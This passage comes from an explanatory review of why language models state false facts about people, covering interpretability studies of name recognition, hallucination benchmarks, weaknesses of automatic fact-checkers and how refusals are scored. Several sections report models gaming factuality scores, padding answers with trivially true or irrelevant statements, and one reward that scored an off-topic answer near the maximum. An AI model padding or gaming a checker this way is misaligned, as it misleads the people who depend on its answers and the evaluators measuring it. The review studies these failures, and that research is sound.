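Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause by training a simple classifier to read facts from the models' internal values. When a model had trained on only one biography of each person, the classifier could hardly ever identify the employer until the text reached the words just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned something like "the person who was born on this date and went to this university works at Meta", instead of linking Meta to the person's name. When a model had trained on five varied biographies of each person, the classifier could identify nearly every fact as soon as the person's name had appeared.

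A count of mentions can therefore be a poor measure of how much a model can learn about someone. If hundreds of websites copy one short article about a minor botanist, the botanist will have many mentions but only one description. A model should be much better at answering questions about a politician with the same number of mentions spread over news reports, interviews and obituaries.

A model could do better on a minor figure's biography than on short questions about the same facts. When asked for a biography, it can start with the name and follow the order of an article it has memorized, whereas a question about the person's employer requires it to recall one fact out of order. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this directly, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the two kinds of test as interchangeable.

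A model's accuracy about one person also depends on the text about other people. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave some people several varied biographies, accuracy rose significantly even for people who had only one. Zucchet and colleagues, who used similar invented biographies, changed how often each person appeared. When some people appeared much more often than others, the models began to link facts to names sooner but then learned about the rarest people more slowly.

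Zucchet and colleagues also found a cause of error unrelated to how much text there was about a person. When they trained already trained models further on biographies of new people, the models lost much of what they had learned about the original people within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new training only partly prevented the loss. These were small models with unusually uniform training data, so the loss may be milder in a commercial chatbot. Still, a model's mistake about a person doesn't prove that it never learned the fact.

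### When a name is familiar but the facts are missing

A chatbot that lacks a fact can still avoid an error by declining to answer. Whether it declines depends partly on whether it recognizes the name. Ferrando and colleagues studied this in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B by asking the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

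The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal values into many separate signals, only a few of which are active at once. For each signal, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. The signals that best separated known from unknown names worked for all four types of subject and were in the middle layers. One responded to known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to unknown ones such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

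Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these signals affect behavior by asking the smaller Gemma chatbot 100 questions about unknown names. When they raised the unknown-name signal, the model refused almost every question. When they removed that signal from the model, refusals became much rarer. Raising the known-name signal reduced refusals only slightly, so recognition of a name did not alone determine whether the model answered. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

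The researchers found the signals in the base model, before Google trained it as a chatbot. Pretraining had apparently produced a way to separate familiar from unfamiliar names, and chatbot training then made refusals depend on it. The signals also affected how the model looks up facts. When the researchers raised the unknown-name signal, the later layers drew less on the name, even if the person was well known.

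Claude 3.5 Haiku has similar signals that switch off its default refusal, and Anthropic's researchers give an example of how they can misfire. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not name one with confidence.

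Karpathy's name activated some of the familiar-name signals, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed those signals strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy. With less text about Karpathy in its training data, the model might not have made the mistake. If a shortage of text alone explained the errors, the model should instead do worst on the person with the least coverage.

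This is still thin evidence for how often familiar names lead models to invent facts. The Anthropic team had to change the signals by much more than their normal range to get clear effects, and raising the signal for unknown names was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name about which the model got just one fact right, although false recognition should be most common for such slightly familiar names.

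### Errors about people with plenty of coverage

Some errors come from something that the model did learn. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, describe them as a contest between associations. They measure how strongly a group of words in the prompt, s, is associated with a group of words in the answer, o, as

Ψ = log [probability of o when the prompt contains s ÷ probability of o overall].

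If a singer's name appears in 2% of answers overall but in 10% of answers to prompts that mention a certain film, the ratio is 5 and Ψ is its natural logarithm, about 1.6. A model is likely to make an error when the wrong answer is more strongly associated with the prompt than the right one.

In one example, researchers had the open model OLMo-7B complete a name beginning with "El" that belonged to a successful singer born in New York. Elvis Crespo fits, but the model also produced singers born elsewhere. When the researchers added that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*, the model became more likely to answer Elton John, who wrote songs for the film.

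This account covers rare facts as a special case. If the training text hardly mentions a person, neither the right answer nor any wrong one has a strong association with the name, so the model's answer is close to a random guess. But the account is hard to test as a whole. Its simple form assumes that the associations in a prompt act independently, and Sun and colleagues present it as an intuition, not a proof.

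Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how often such errors happen. They had two small open models complete 12,293 factual sentences from Wikidata, such as where someone was born. For each wrong answer, they blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the predictions changed by more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he lived and worked for years, would be a typical case. They classed errors that hardly depended on the name as unassociated.

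The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B as shares of all answers, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

| | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

Associated errors rose from about 1% of all errors in the least popular group to 29% in the most popular. This is good evidence that a shortage of text is not the only cause of errors, but not that it is a minor one. The total error rate halved as subjects became more popular, and most errors about popular subjects were still unassociated. Cheang and colleagues would also have classed more errors as associated if they had set a lower threshold.

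Associated errors are harder to detect than unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained detectors to tell wrong answers from right ones using the model's internal values, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best detector for Llama scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones. They also trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly before the training.

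Both models in that study were small. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each at two levels of reasoning. They paired scientists with similar careers and wrote 2,925 descriptions, each of which fitted both scientists in a pair except for one detail that ruled one of them out. The models had to choose the right scientist without web search. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini to 37.2% for DeepSeek without reasoning. When the researchers supplied both scientists' profiles, no model had an error rate above 3.4%.

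Hu and colleagues also asked the models about the deciding detail for each scientist separately. Depending on the model, between 36% and 80% of its errors were on pairs for which it had answered both questions correctly. In those cases, the model could produce the facts but failed to use them when comparing the two scientists. Missing knowledge still mattered a lot. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose wrongly in 6.3% of cases when it had answered both questions correctly and in 37.2% when it had not.

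Hu and colleagues found that every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if models simply preferred the more famous name. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. They measured fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the models instead follow specific associations, such as between a scientist and an award or institution, but they did not measure these. A simpler explanation for the result on fame is that models have learned more about famous scientists, which makes it easier for them to use the deciding detail to rule one out. If so, more text reduces errors but doesn't prevent them all.

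### Guesses from names

Shortage and association can also cause an error together. The model that called the Canadian architect Samuel Oboh Nigerian was probably trained on little text about Oboh himself, but it was trained on text about people with similar names, and it used their nationality.

Such guesses are often right, which inflates the score. A model whose training text never mentioned Maren Tolvik, the invented botanist from earlier, could still write that she was Norwegian, studied biology and published on plants, and the checker would count each statement as supported. Some of a model's precision on obscure people comes from good guessing rather than memory. Birthdays are a better test of memory because a name gives no clue to them.

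Guessing nationality from a name also fails more often for some people than for others. Immigrants, their children, and people who married into another culture are more likely to have names that suggest the wrong nationality. A model may therefore write a more accurate biography of one person than of another, even when its training data contains equally little text about both.

The experiments on invented people suggest a remedy. Zucchet and colleagues compared their models with a "no knowledge" baseline, the best a model could do if it knew how common each birthplace or employer was but nothing about any individual. A researcher could create a similar baseline for a biography test by making up another Norwegian name, asking the model for a biography of a botanist with that name, and checking the answer against Tolvik's article. If the article supported 25% of the statements by chance, a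 score of 30% on Tolvik would be much less impressive than it looks.

### What happens when there is no text at all

If a shortage of text were enough to explain hallucination, all models should do about equally badly on subjects with no text at all. Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this in *PHANTOMBENCH* with more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They made these by recombining parts of real ones and discarded any that appeared in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They then asked models what each one was, when and where it originated, and whether it existed, and counted any answer other than an abstention as a hallucination.

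Hallucination rates differed widely among the six models tested on the full set. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 7.3% of questions and Gemma 3 12B on 73.3%. Neither had any text about these subjects to learn from, so the difference must come from how the models respond to unfamiliar names. Larger models were not always more cautious. When asked "where" questions about invented names of events, creative works and places, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 gave an answer 16% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter version did so 43% of the time.

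The wording of the question also mattered. On average, the six models hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether something existed and on 33.4% of questions about what it meant. A biography prompt is closer to the second kind, because "Tell me a bio of" assumes the person exists.

Jung and Gonen also asked whether invented subjects can stand in for real but rare ones. They compared how often eight models abstained on invented subjects, on rare ones with at most 15 mentions in Dolma, and on common ones with at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented subjects correlated at 0.755 with those on rare subjects and at 0.322 with those on common subjects.

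They conclude that invented subjects are a practical proxy for rare ones. The correlation supports using this proxy to compare models, but it doesn't mean that a model abstains equally often on both. Fan and colleagues found that models often declined questions about invented items while guessing about obscure real ones. Both results can hold if models that abstain more on invented subjects also abstain more on rare real ones, but every model guesses somewhat more often about the real ones.

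*PHANTOMBENCH* also contains no invented people, because Jung and Gonen removed personal names from their source data. An unfamiliar personal name is less suspicious than a term like "entermolecule chemistry", since models have no information about most real people. Models might decline questions about invented people more readily, because their training included many requests about private individuals, or less readily, because the names look ordinary, and the benchmark's results can't show which.

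### Choosing famous, obscure or invented people

A researcher who wants to find faults that carry over to other subjects should include famous people. The training text describes them often and in many ways, so a model's errors about them are less likely to come from missing information and more likely to come from confused associations or failed recall. These errors are rarer, so the test needs more names, or prompts that ask for more detail than the opening lines of an encyclopedia article give.

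People about whom a chatbot has only a little information are the best test of whether it treats a familiar name as enough to write from. Page views are a poor way to find them, because the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar names differs between models. A better method would be to ask each model a few short questions about every candidate, then request biographies of the people for whom it answered only one or two correctly. The lists would differ between models, so they would be more useful for studying the causes of errors than for ranking the models.

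Questions about obscure people with Wikipedia articles test how well a model retains facts that its training text described only briefly. Researchers should report results for dates separately from results for nationality and occupation, which a model can often guess. If they can search the training data, they should also report how varied the text about each person is.

A model can't have memorized facts about an invented person, so any biography it writes of one is wrong, and nobody has to check it against a reference text. The name must not belong to a real person, which is hard to ensure. Ferrando and colleagues used "Wilson Brown" as the name of a nonexistent basketball player, but many real people have that name. The list also needs real, little-known people, because otherwise a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

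## Whether the automatic checking measures truth

Researchers leave nearly all of the checking in biography tests to software. The software sometimes rejects true statements and accepts false ones, so a score depends on the software as well as on the model.

### One sentence on its way to a score

Suppose a model writes this about Maren Tolvik, the invented botanist: "In 1962 she joined the Oslo botanical garden, where she wrote a guide to the plants of Svalbard." Everything in the sentence is right except the year, which should be 1964.

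A checker first splits the sentence into statements. Suppose one statement fails the check. If the checker made two statements, one about joining the garden in 1962 and one about the guide, the sentence scores 50%. If it made five (she worked at a botanical garden, the garden was in Oslo, she joined in 1962, she wrote a guide, the guide covered Svalbard), the same sentence scores 80%.

Min and colleagues used InstructGPT to do the splitting for FActScore and gave it several worked examples to imitate. One example turns a sentence about an American football player's four teams into eight statements, listing each team once on its own and once with the words "during his professional career", so a wrong team would count as two errors. Splitting is also unstable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore, Song and colleagues' checker,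 twice on the same answers. The two runs produced identical lists of statements for fewer than half of the answers.

FActScore's checker then retrieves only five passages of up to 256 tokens each as evidence, so it can miss the one that gives 1964. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by the version of their checker that was best at judging single statements. In 21 cases, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. A checker can refute some statements only by reading the whole article, such as a claim that an actor appeared in a film the article never mentions.

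Checkers that search the web can miss even more. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a study of fact-checking in general, recorded which pages reached the model that gave the verdict. In one test, only six of 39 claims reached that model with all the pages cited for them in the reference data.

Next, a language model judges the statement against the evidence. In five of the 30 wrong verdicts, irrelevant passages led to the error, and the judge answered correctly when given only the right passage. Two more wrong verdicts involved statements that made sense only in the context of the original sentence. Min and colleagues also tried having the judge turn each statement into a question and compare its answer with the expected one. When the question was the job of Samuel Oboh, a Canadian architect, the judge answered "Vice President" and the expected answer was "Architect". Both were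 correct, but because they differed, the judge marked the statement as unsupported.

Some newer checkers save time by skipping the search for certain claims. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a checker called FaStFact uses a model's confidence to decide which claims don't need a search. This is risky for biographies, because a model can be confident from the name alone that someone called Oboh is Nigerian.

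### How wrong verdicts can produce the right average

FActScore's automatic checker came within two points of the human score even though it misjudged many individual statements. Suppose a model writes 100 statements, of which 58 are supported and 42 are not. The checker wrongly rejects 12 of the 58 and wrongly accepts 12 of the 42. It reports 58 − 12 + 12 = 58 supported statements, the correct total, although 24 of its verdicts are wrong.

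The numbers in this example are invented but close to the real ones. On ChatGPT's biographies, one version of the checker came within 0.4 points of the human score. Its F1 for finding unsupported statements was 70.5, compared with about 71 in the example. Another version, with ChatGPT as the judge, was better at judging single statements, with an F1 of 80.2, but its average score was 6.8 points too high. Most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported statements, so they didn't cancel out.

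The errors may also stop cancelling when the researcher tests a different model. If p is the share of statements that are really supported, a is the share of those that the checker wrongly rejects, and b is the share of unsupported statements that it wrongly accepts, then

reported score = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b.

In the example, a is 12/58, or 21%, and b is 12/42, or 29%. With the same error rates, a model whose true score is 90% would get 74%, and one whose true score is 20% would get 39%. The checker would rank them correctly but shrink the gap from 70 points to 35.

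This shrinkage appears in the tests that Fonseca Lage and Ostermann ran on four open models as judges, using FActScore's human labels.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% | 29.0 points |
| Gemma | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% | 18.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 17.2 points |
| Olmo | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% | 15.3 points |
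| Qwen | 42.8% | 49.7% | 52.6% | 9.8 points |

All four judges ranked the three systems correctly but understated the differences between them. Qwen's estimate was almost exactly right for InstructGPT but 19 points too low for PerplexityAI. The formula is only a rough guide, since error rates vary with the text, but it shows why a checker that was accurate on one model may be inaccurate on the next.

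The version that was within 0.4 points on ChatGPT was 9.9 points too low on PerplexityAI, so the two-point accuracy depended on using the better version for each system. A researcher who tests a new model has no human score for choosing between the versions, and Min and colleagues advise running both.

Wrong rejections matter more as models improve. Suppose that 970 of a model's 1,000 statements are supported and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of those. It will reject about 49 supported statements, more than the 30 that are unsupported. A measured error rate of a few percent may therefore consist mostly of the checker's mistakes.

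### True statements that Wikipedia leaves out

Even a perfect judge would reject a true statement that the knowledge source doesn't contain, such as the earlier one about Tolvik's cello. To measure how often this happened, Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported statements from ChatGPT's biographies of people in the two most obscure bands and searched the whole web for support. They found it for three. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir called *Cut*, which her Wikipedia article didn't mention but Google Books listed.

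Three out of 30 is 10%, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The sample still helps show whether short Wikipedia articles explain why ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. If 10% of the unsupported statements about the most obscure people were true, the 16% would rise to about 24%, and if 27% were true, it would rise to about 39%. Gaps in Wikipedia therefore probably explain some of the fall but not most of it.

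Amatya and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed the source. They checked biographies written by six versions of a small open model, first against ten web search results per statement and then against the person's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for the versions that wrote at length, and from 35.1% to 14.0% for the original model. The article supported about two fifths of the statements that the web supported. Two versions also moved from below the original model to above it in the ranking.

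Gaps in Wikipedia account for only part of those 20 points. The second check searched the article by matching keywords in windows of 25 words, and it often missed evidence. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample by hand and agreed that Wikipedia supported 22% of the statements this check had rejected. Some of the extra statements that the web supported weren't about the person, so nobody would expect to find them in that person's article. Still, the result means that a precision score is hard to interpret without knowing which source was used to check the statements.

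The checker's source can also be out of date. FActScore's checker uses a copy of English Wikipedia from April 1, 2023, and Amatya and colleagues used one from the same year. If Tolvik died in 2024, a checker using either copy would reject the correct date of death and might accept a statement that she is still alive. This rarely affects long-dead botanists, but it could affect many statements about athletes and serving politicians. An old copy is also unfair to newer models, whose training text is more recent. Researchers can download a new copy, but they must then rescore the older models before comparing them with new ones.

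### When two people share a name

Even when the checker judges every statement correctly, it can give a high score to a false biography. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), Chiang and Lee give the example of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. A Llama 2 model wrote a single biography that gave the swimmer's birth year, 1936, and the football figure's death year, 1970. Wikipedia supports each date for one of the men, so the biography scores 100%, although the two dates together fit neither.

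Chiang and Lee collected 500 names like this from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They gave models the five Wikipedia passages that best matched each name and asked for a biography. They also proposed a corrected score, D-FActScore. The evaluator groups the statements that a reader would take to be about the same person, then finds the Wikipedia article that best fits each group and checks every statement in the group against that article alone. In Hanley's case, all the statements form one group, so either the birth date or the death date must fail.

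Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models in both ways.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on the ordinary measure but lower on the corrected one. Llama mostly copied sentences from the passages, so each statement was accurate but the people were mixed up. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate, clearly marked biography for each person. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators, although its scores were up to 8 points too high.

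The fault is probably rarer in ordinary biography tests, because Chiang and Lee chose names likely to cause it and supplied passages that often described several people. FActScore's automatic checker searches only the article about the person on the list, so it would reject the other Hanley's death date. Checkers that search the whole web are more likely to accept it.

D-FActScore is harder to apply on the web, because the evaluator must first work out which pages are about the same person. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student with a LinkedIn profile and several pages listing papers under the same name. Most checkers don't attempt this. According to *EAVer* (2026), FActScore and VeriScore verify each claim independently, whereas EAVer's checker groups related claims and reuses the evidence it finds. This avoids repeated searches and could also make it easier to notice that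 two dates come from different people's pages.

### Padding a biography with safe statements

A model can also raise its precision by adding statements that are almost certain to be true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could easily score over 80% without conveying substantial knowledge.

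Splitting a sentence into separate statements can itself create a mild form of padding. For example, the sentence "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 12" is false because the mission was Apollo 11. A checker might split it into three statements: that Collins was a pilot, that he was a Command Module Pilot, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 12. The first two are true, so the sentence scores 67% even though its main point is wrong.

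CORE, the remedy that Jiang and colleagues propose, is a filter that runs after the splitting and before the checking. It gives each statement c a weight,

w(c) = −log P(c | H),

where H is a set of bland claims that hold for almost anyone in the test, such as "this is a person" or "this person exists", and P is the probability of c given those claims. With natural logarithms, a statement with a probability of 90% has a weight of 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6. CORE then selects the set of statements with the largest total weight, on the condition that no selected statement implies another. It also drops statements that follow from the bland claims. Only the selected statements count toward precision.

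For the Collins sentence, CORE would normally keep only the statement about Apollo 12, so the score would be 0%. This removes the reward for padding, but it also gives no credit for correctly calling Collins a pilot. Jiang and colleagues tested how well the filter handles deliberately padded text but did not compare its scores with human judgments, so it is unclear how often it scores ordinary biographies too low.

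### Five training methods on one benchmark

Developers have started to use automatic scores as training targets, and a model trained to raise a score may learn to pad even when no one asks it to.

Amatya and colleagues tested five training methods whose inventors had all reported gains in factual accuracy. FLAME trains a model to prefer its own higher-precision answers. FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. FactGRPO rewards long answers with many supported claims. KnowRL rewards correct short answers and gives a smaller reward for admitting ignorance. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds that estimate to the prompt, and bases the reward on it.

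The researchers first rebuilt each method in its original setup but could not fully reproduce any of the published results. FLAME improved biographies by 2.6 points, compared with the published 5.6, and didn't keep the model as helpful as originally reported. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher than its starting model, but the version the researchers retrained scored 2.6 points lower, partly because they left out some of the training data. FactGRPO originally raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 47.1%. The researchers' run, with about a tenth of the training, raised it from 35.8% to 36.9%.

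They then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored the results with VeriScore. The table covers the 490 biographies they could compare across all versions. Its last two columns leave out statements that another language model classified as irrelevant to the request. F1@20 is the F1@K score described earlier, with K set to 20.

| Training method | Statements per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant only | F1@20, relevant only |
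|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6% |

No method gave a substantial gain. Only two improvements in the table were statistically significant. FAITH raised precision on relevant statements by 9 points, but its biographies averaged three words. FactGRPO raised F1@20 on relevant statements by 1.7 points, but the gain was no longer significant when full recall required 23 supported statements instead of 20.

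The methods did no better on 248 other requests for factual answers or on two sets of short questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, FAITH lowered accuracy by about 25 points and FactGRPO by about 18.

FactGRPO's reward helps explain why. Its main term is S ÷ (1 + T), where T is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number of supported ones, so it doesn't depend on whether the claims answer the question. In a first run, the model said it had no information about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, and then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type. This answer scored 0.93 on the main term, close to the maximum of 1. A second run added a reward for relevance, but it was worth at most 0.1 and made no measurable difference.

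True but irrelevant statements were common even without that reward. Each version that wrote at length included them in 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies, or about two fifths. Repetition also raised scores. In one case, VeriScore counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported statements about the same woman.

Removing irrelevant statements lowered precision on biographies by 4 to 7 points for the versions that wrote at length. The true effect is probably smaller, because the filter removed too much. Two of the researchers independently labeled 300 statements by hand. Among the statements they agreed on, 99% of those the filter kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. A developer who uses such a filter should therefore have someone read a sample of the statements it removes.

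The same hand check also tested VeriScore. Where the two researchers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the statements it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those rates held for all the biographies, the original model's precision would be about 0.97 × 35% + 0.35 × 65%, or 57%, instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because the sample wasn't random and the researchers agreed about web support on only 78% of the statements they both labeled. But a possible error of 22 points is far larger than any gain in the table.

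The five methods could still work, since the study tested each with only one training run on one small model and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. FactGRPO might have done better with its full training. The results do show that changing the checker, source or relevance filter can change a score more than the training does, so a gain of a few points on a single checker is weak evidence that a model has become more truthful.

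### Open checkers

A company can withdraw the commercial model that a checker runs on, as happened with the version of InstructGPT that FActScore used. OpenFActScore, the rebuilt checker from Fonseca Lage and Ostermann, uses models that researchers can copy and keep, so they can score old and new biographies with the same software.

Using open models makes a score repeatable but not necessarily correct. GPT-4 scored 1.5 points higher than ChatGPT on one of the original checkers, 0.5 points lower on the other and 3.6 points higher on OpenFActScore, so the three results don't establish which model is more accurate.

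### Correcting a score with a small trusted sample

A researcher who can't afford to check every statement by hand can check a few hundred and use them to correct the automatic score. The basic formula, from a method called prediction-powered inference, is

corrected score = automatic score on all statements + average of (trusted verdict − automatic verdict) on the sample,

where a verdict is 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. Suppose that a checker accepts 62% of 5,000 statements. On a random sample of 250, it accepts 60% and a trusted annotator accepts 70%. The checker is 10 points too low on the sample, so the corrected score is 72%.

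The correction removes the checker's average bias, but the corrected estimate's margin of error still depends on how often the checker is wrong. The margin is about ±4 points if the checker misjudges 10% of the sample, and about ±6 if it misjudges 24%, as in the earlier example. The larger margin is no better than ignoring the checker and averaging the 250 trusted verdicts. Later versions of the method therefore give the checker less weight when it is less reliable.

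Cowen-Breen and colleagues extended the method to several checkers with different costs and tested it on the biographies of 524 computer scientists mentioned earlier. Their cheap checkers were groups of one to three copies of a small Gemini model, which debated each case for up to two rounds. Given 250 trusted verdicts and the same budget, their method had a smaller error than every alternative they tried. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time, or slightly less at the largest budgets.

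The "right answer" in that test, however, was the majority of five verdicts by a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than a human judgment. Cowen-Breen and colleagues justify this with an earlier study in which ChatGPT's judgments matched human ones on over 95% of 100 cases. The test is good evidence that the statistics work, but a corrected score still includes any mistakes that the larger model makes consistently.

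It also measured something different from FActScore. The judge checked whether each biography was consistent with known facts about the person. A biography that gave 1945 as the year the mathematician Richard Hamming joined Bell Labs failed, because the year in the known facts was 1946. The judge would probably have missed an invented award unless it contradicted one of the known facts.

A correction for one model shouldn't be reused for another, since a checker can accept too many claims from one and reject too many from the other. Each new model needs its own trusted sample. This takes much less work than checking everything, and it would have shown Amatya and colleagues whether VeriScore's wrong rejections affected all six versions equally.

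### People who check their own biographies

The subject of a biography often knows whether a statement is true without looking it up, while annotators can only judge it against the evidence they find. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Monperrus, a software researcher, prompted dozens of models with "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the errors himself. He could reject details that a web search might never settle, such as Grok 4's claim that he was interested in photography. He also caught small errors in checkable facts, such as dating his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008.

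Monperrus's results list 33 models, of which 13 made no errors, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4 made nine and gpt-oss-20b at least ten. Newer models weren't always better, as GPT-5 made none and GPT-5.1 made two. He counted errors without dividing by the number of statements, so a model could do well by saying little. The longest answer was eight times as long as the shortest, which came from GPT-5-nano, one of the models without errors.

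Monperrus also tested whether language models could do the marking for him. The best of five, Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.93, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, 0.29. But he gave them a list of every error he had already found in any biography, and they only had to recognize which ones appeared in a given text. They couldn't have found a new error this way, so the 0.93 doesn't mean Gemini can replace him.

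One person's biography is too little evidence for ranking models, and a researcher with many publications isn't typical of people without a Wikipedia article. Monperrus suggests extending the test to more researchers. If several hundred people with different backgrounds each checked a few statements about themselves, their verdicts could also serve as the trusted sample for correcting an automatic score. That would give a usable estimate for people Wikipedia doesn't cover, if the automatic checker had some other source to search.

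## How refusals to answer should be counted

Even with a perfect checker, a researcher would have to decide how to score a model that declines to answer. That choice alone can determine which of two models looks better.

### One hundred people, two models

Suppose a researcher asks two models where 100 people were born. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right. Model B answers 50 questions, gets 45 right and replies "I don't know" to the other 50.

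| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers ÷ all questions) | 60% | 45% | A |
| Error rate (wrong answers ÷ all questions) | 40% | 5% | B |
| Precision (right answers ÷ attempted questions) | 60% | 90% | B |

A refusal counts the same as a wrong answer in accuracy, and the same as a right answer in the error rate. Precision leaves refusals out, as FActScore does with refused biographies. A model that correctly answered one easy question out of 100 and declined the rest would have perfect precision and an error rate of zero, but an accuracy of 1%.

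Suppose also that A and B have learned the same facts and differ only in how readily they guess. Then 15 of A's 50 extra answers are right and 35 are wrong. A genealogist who checks every answer against parish records might find the 15 right answers useful, but a newspaper that prints answers unchecked would be better off with B.

### PersonQA and the headlines about o3

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reported the models' results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. OpenAI defined accuracy as how often a model answered correctly, and the hallucination rate only as "how often the model hallucinated".

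| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remaining questions | Wrong share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (earlier model) | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI published only the accuracy and hallucination rates. The last two columns are calculated from them, assuming that both rates are shares of all questions and that the models declined the rest. This is the most likely reading, because if the rates covered only attempted questions, each model's two rates should add up to about 100%, but o1's add up to 63%.

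OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less. It said o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones because it makes more claims overall, but added that the cause needed more research. The figures fit this explanation. Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted about 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. A model with o1's knowledge that guessed more often could have produced the same result.

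The figures therefore don't show that o3 knew less about people than o1. They do suggest that its answers were less trustworthy, since 36% of the answers it attempted were wrong, compared with 25% for o1. That decline is much smaller than the doubling from 16% to 33% implies. Only o4-mini did worse than o1 on every measure.

Press reports focused on the hallucination rates. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reported that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1, and o4-mini "almost half the time". Both statements match OpenAI's figures, but OpenAI designed the test to elicit hallucinations, so o4-mini's rate on it doesn't show how often it hallucinates in ordinary conversation.

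*OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) also reported PersonQA hallucination rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5, so o3 was only three points above GPT-4o, released the year before. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found the rise from o1 to o3 interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. He added that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test. Without the list of people, outsiders can't tell how obscure they are, which could affect the rates as much as the choice of model.

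### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep making things up partly because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses September 10 has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while one that replies "I don't know" has none. More generally, when a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, an answer's expected score is its probability of being right, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

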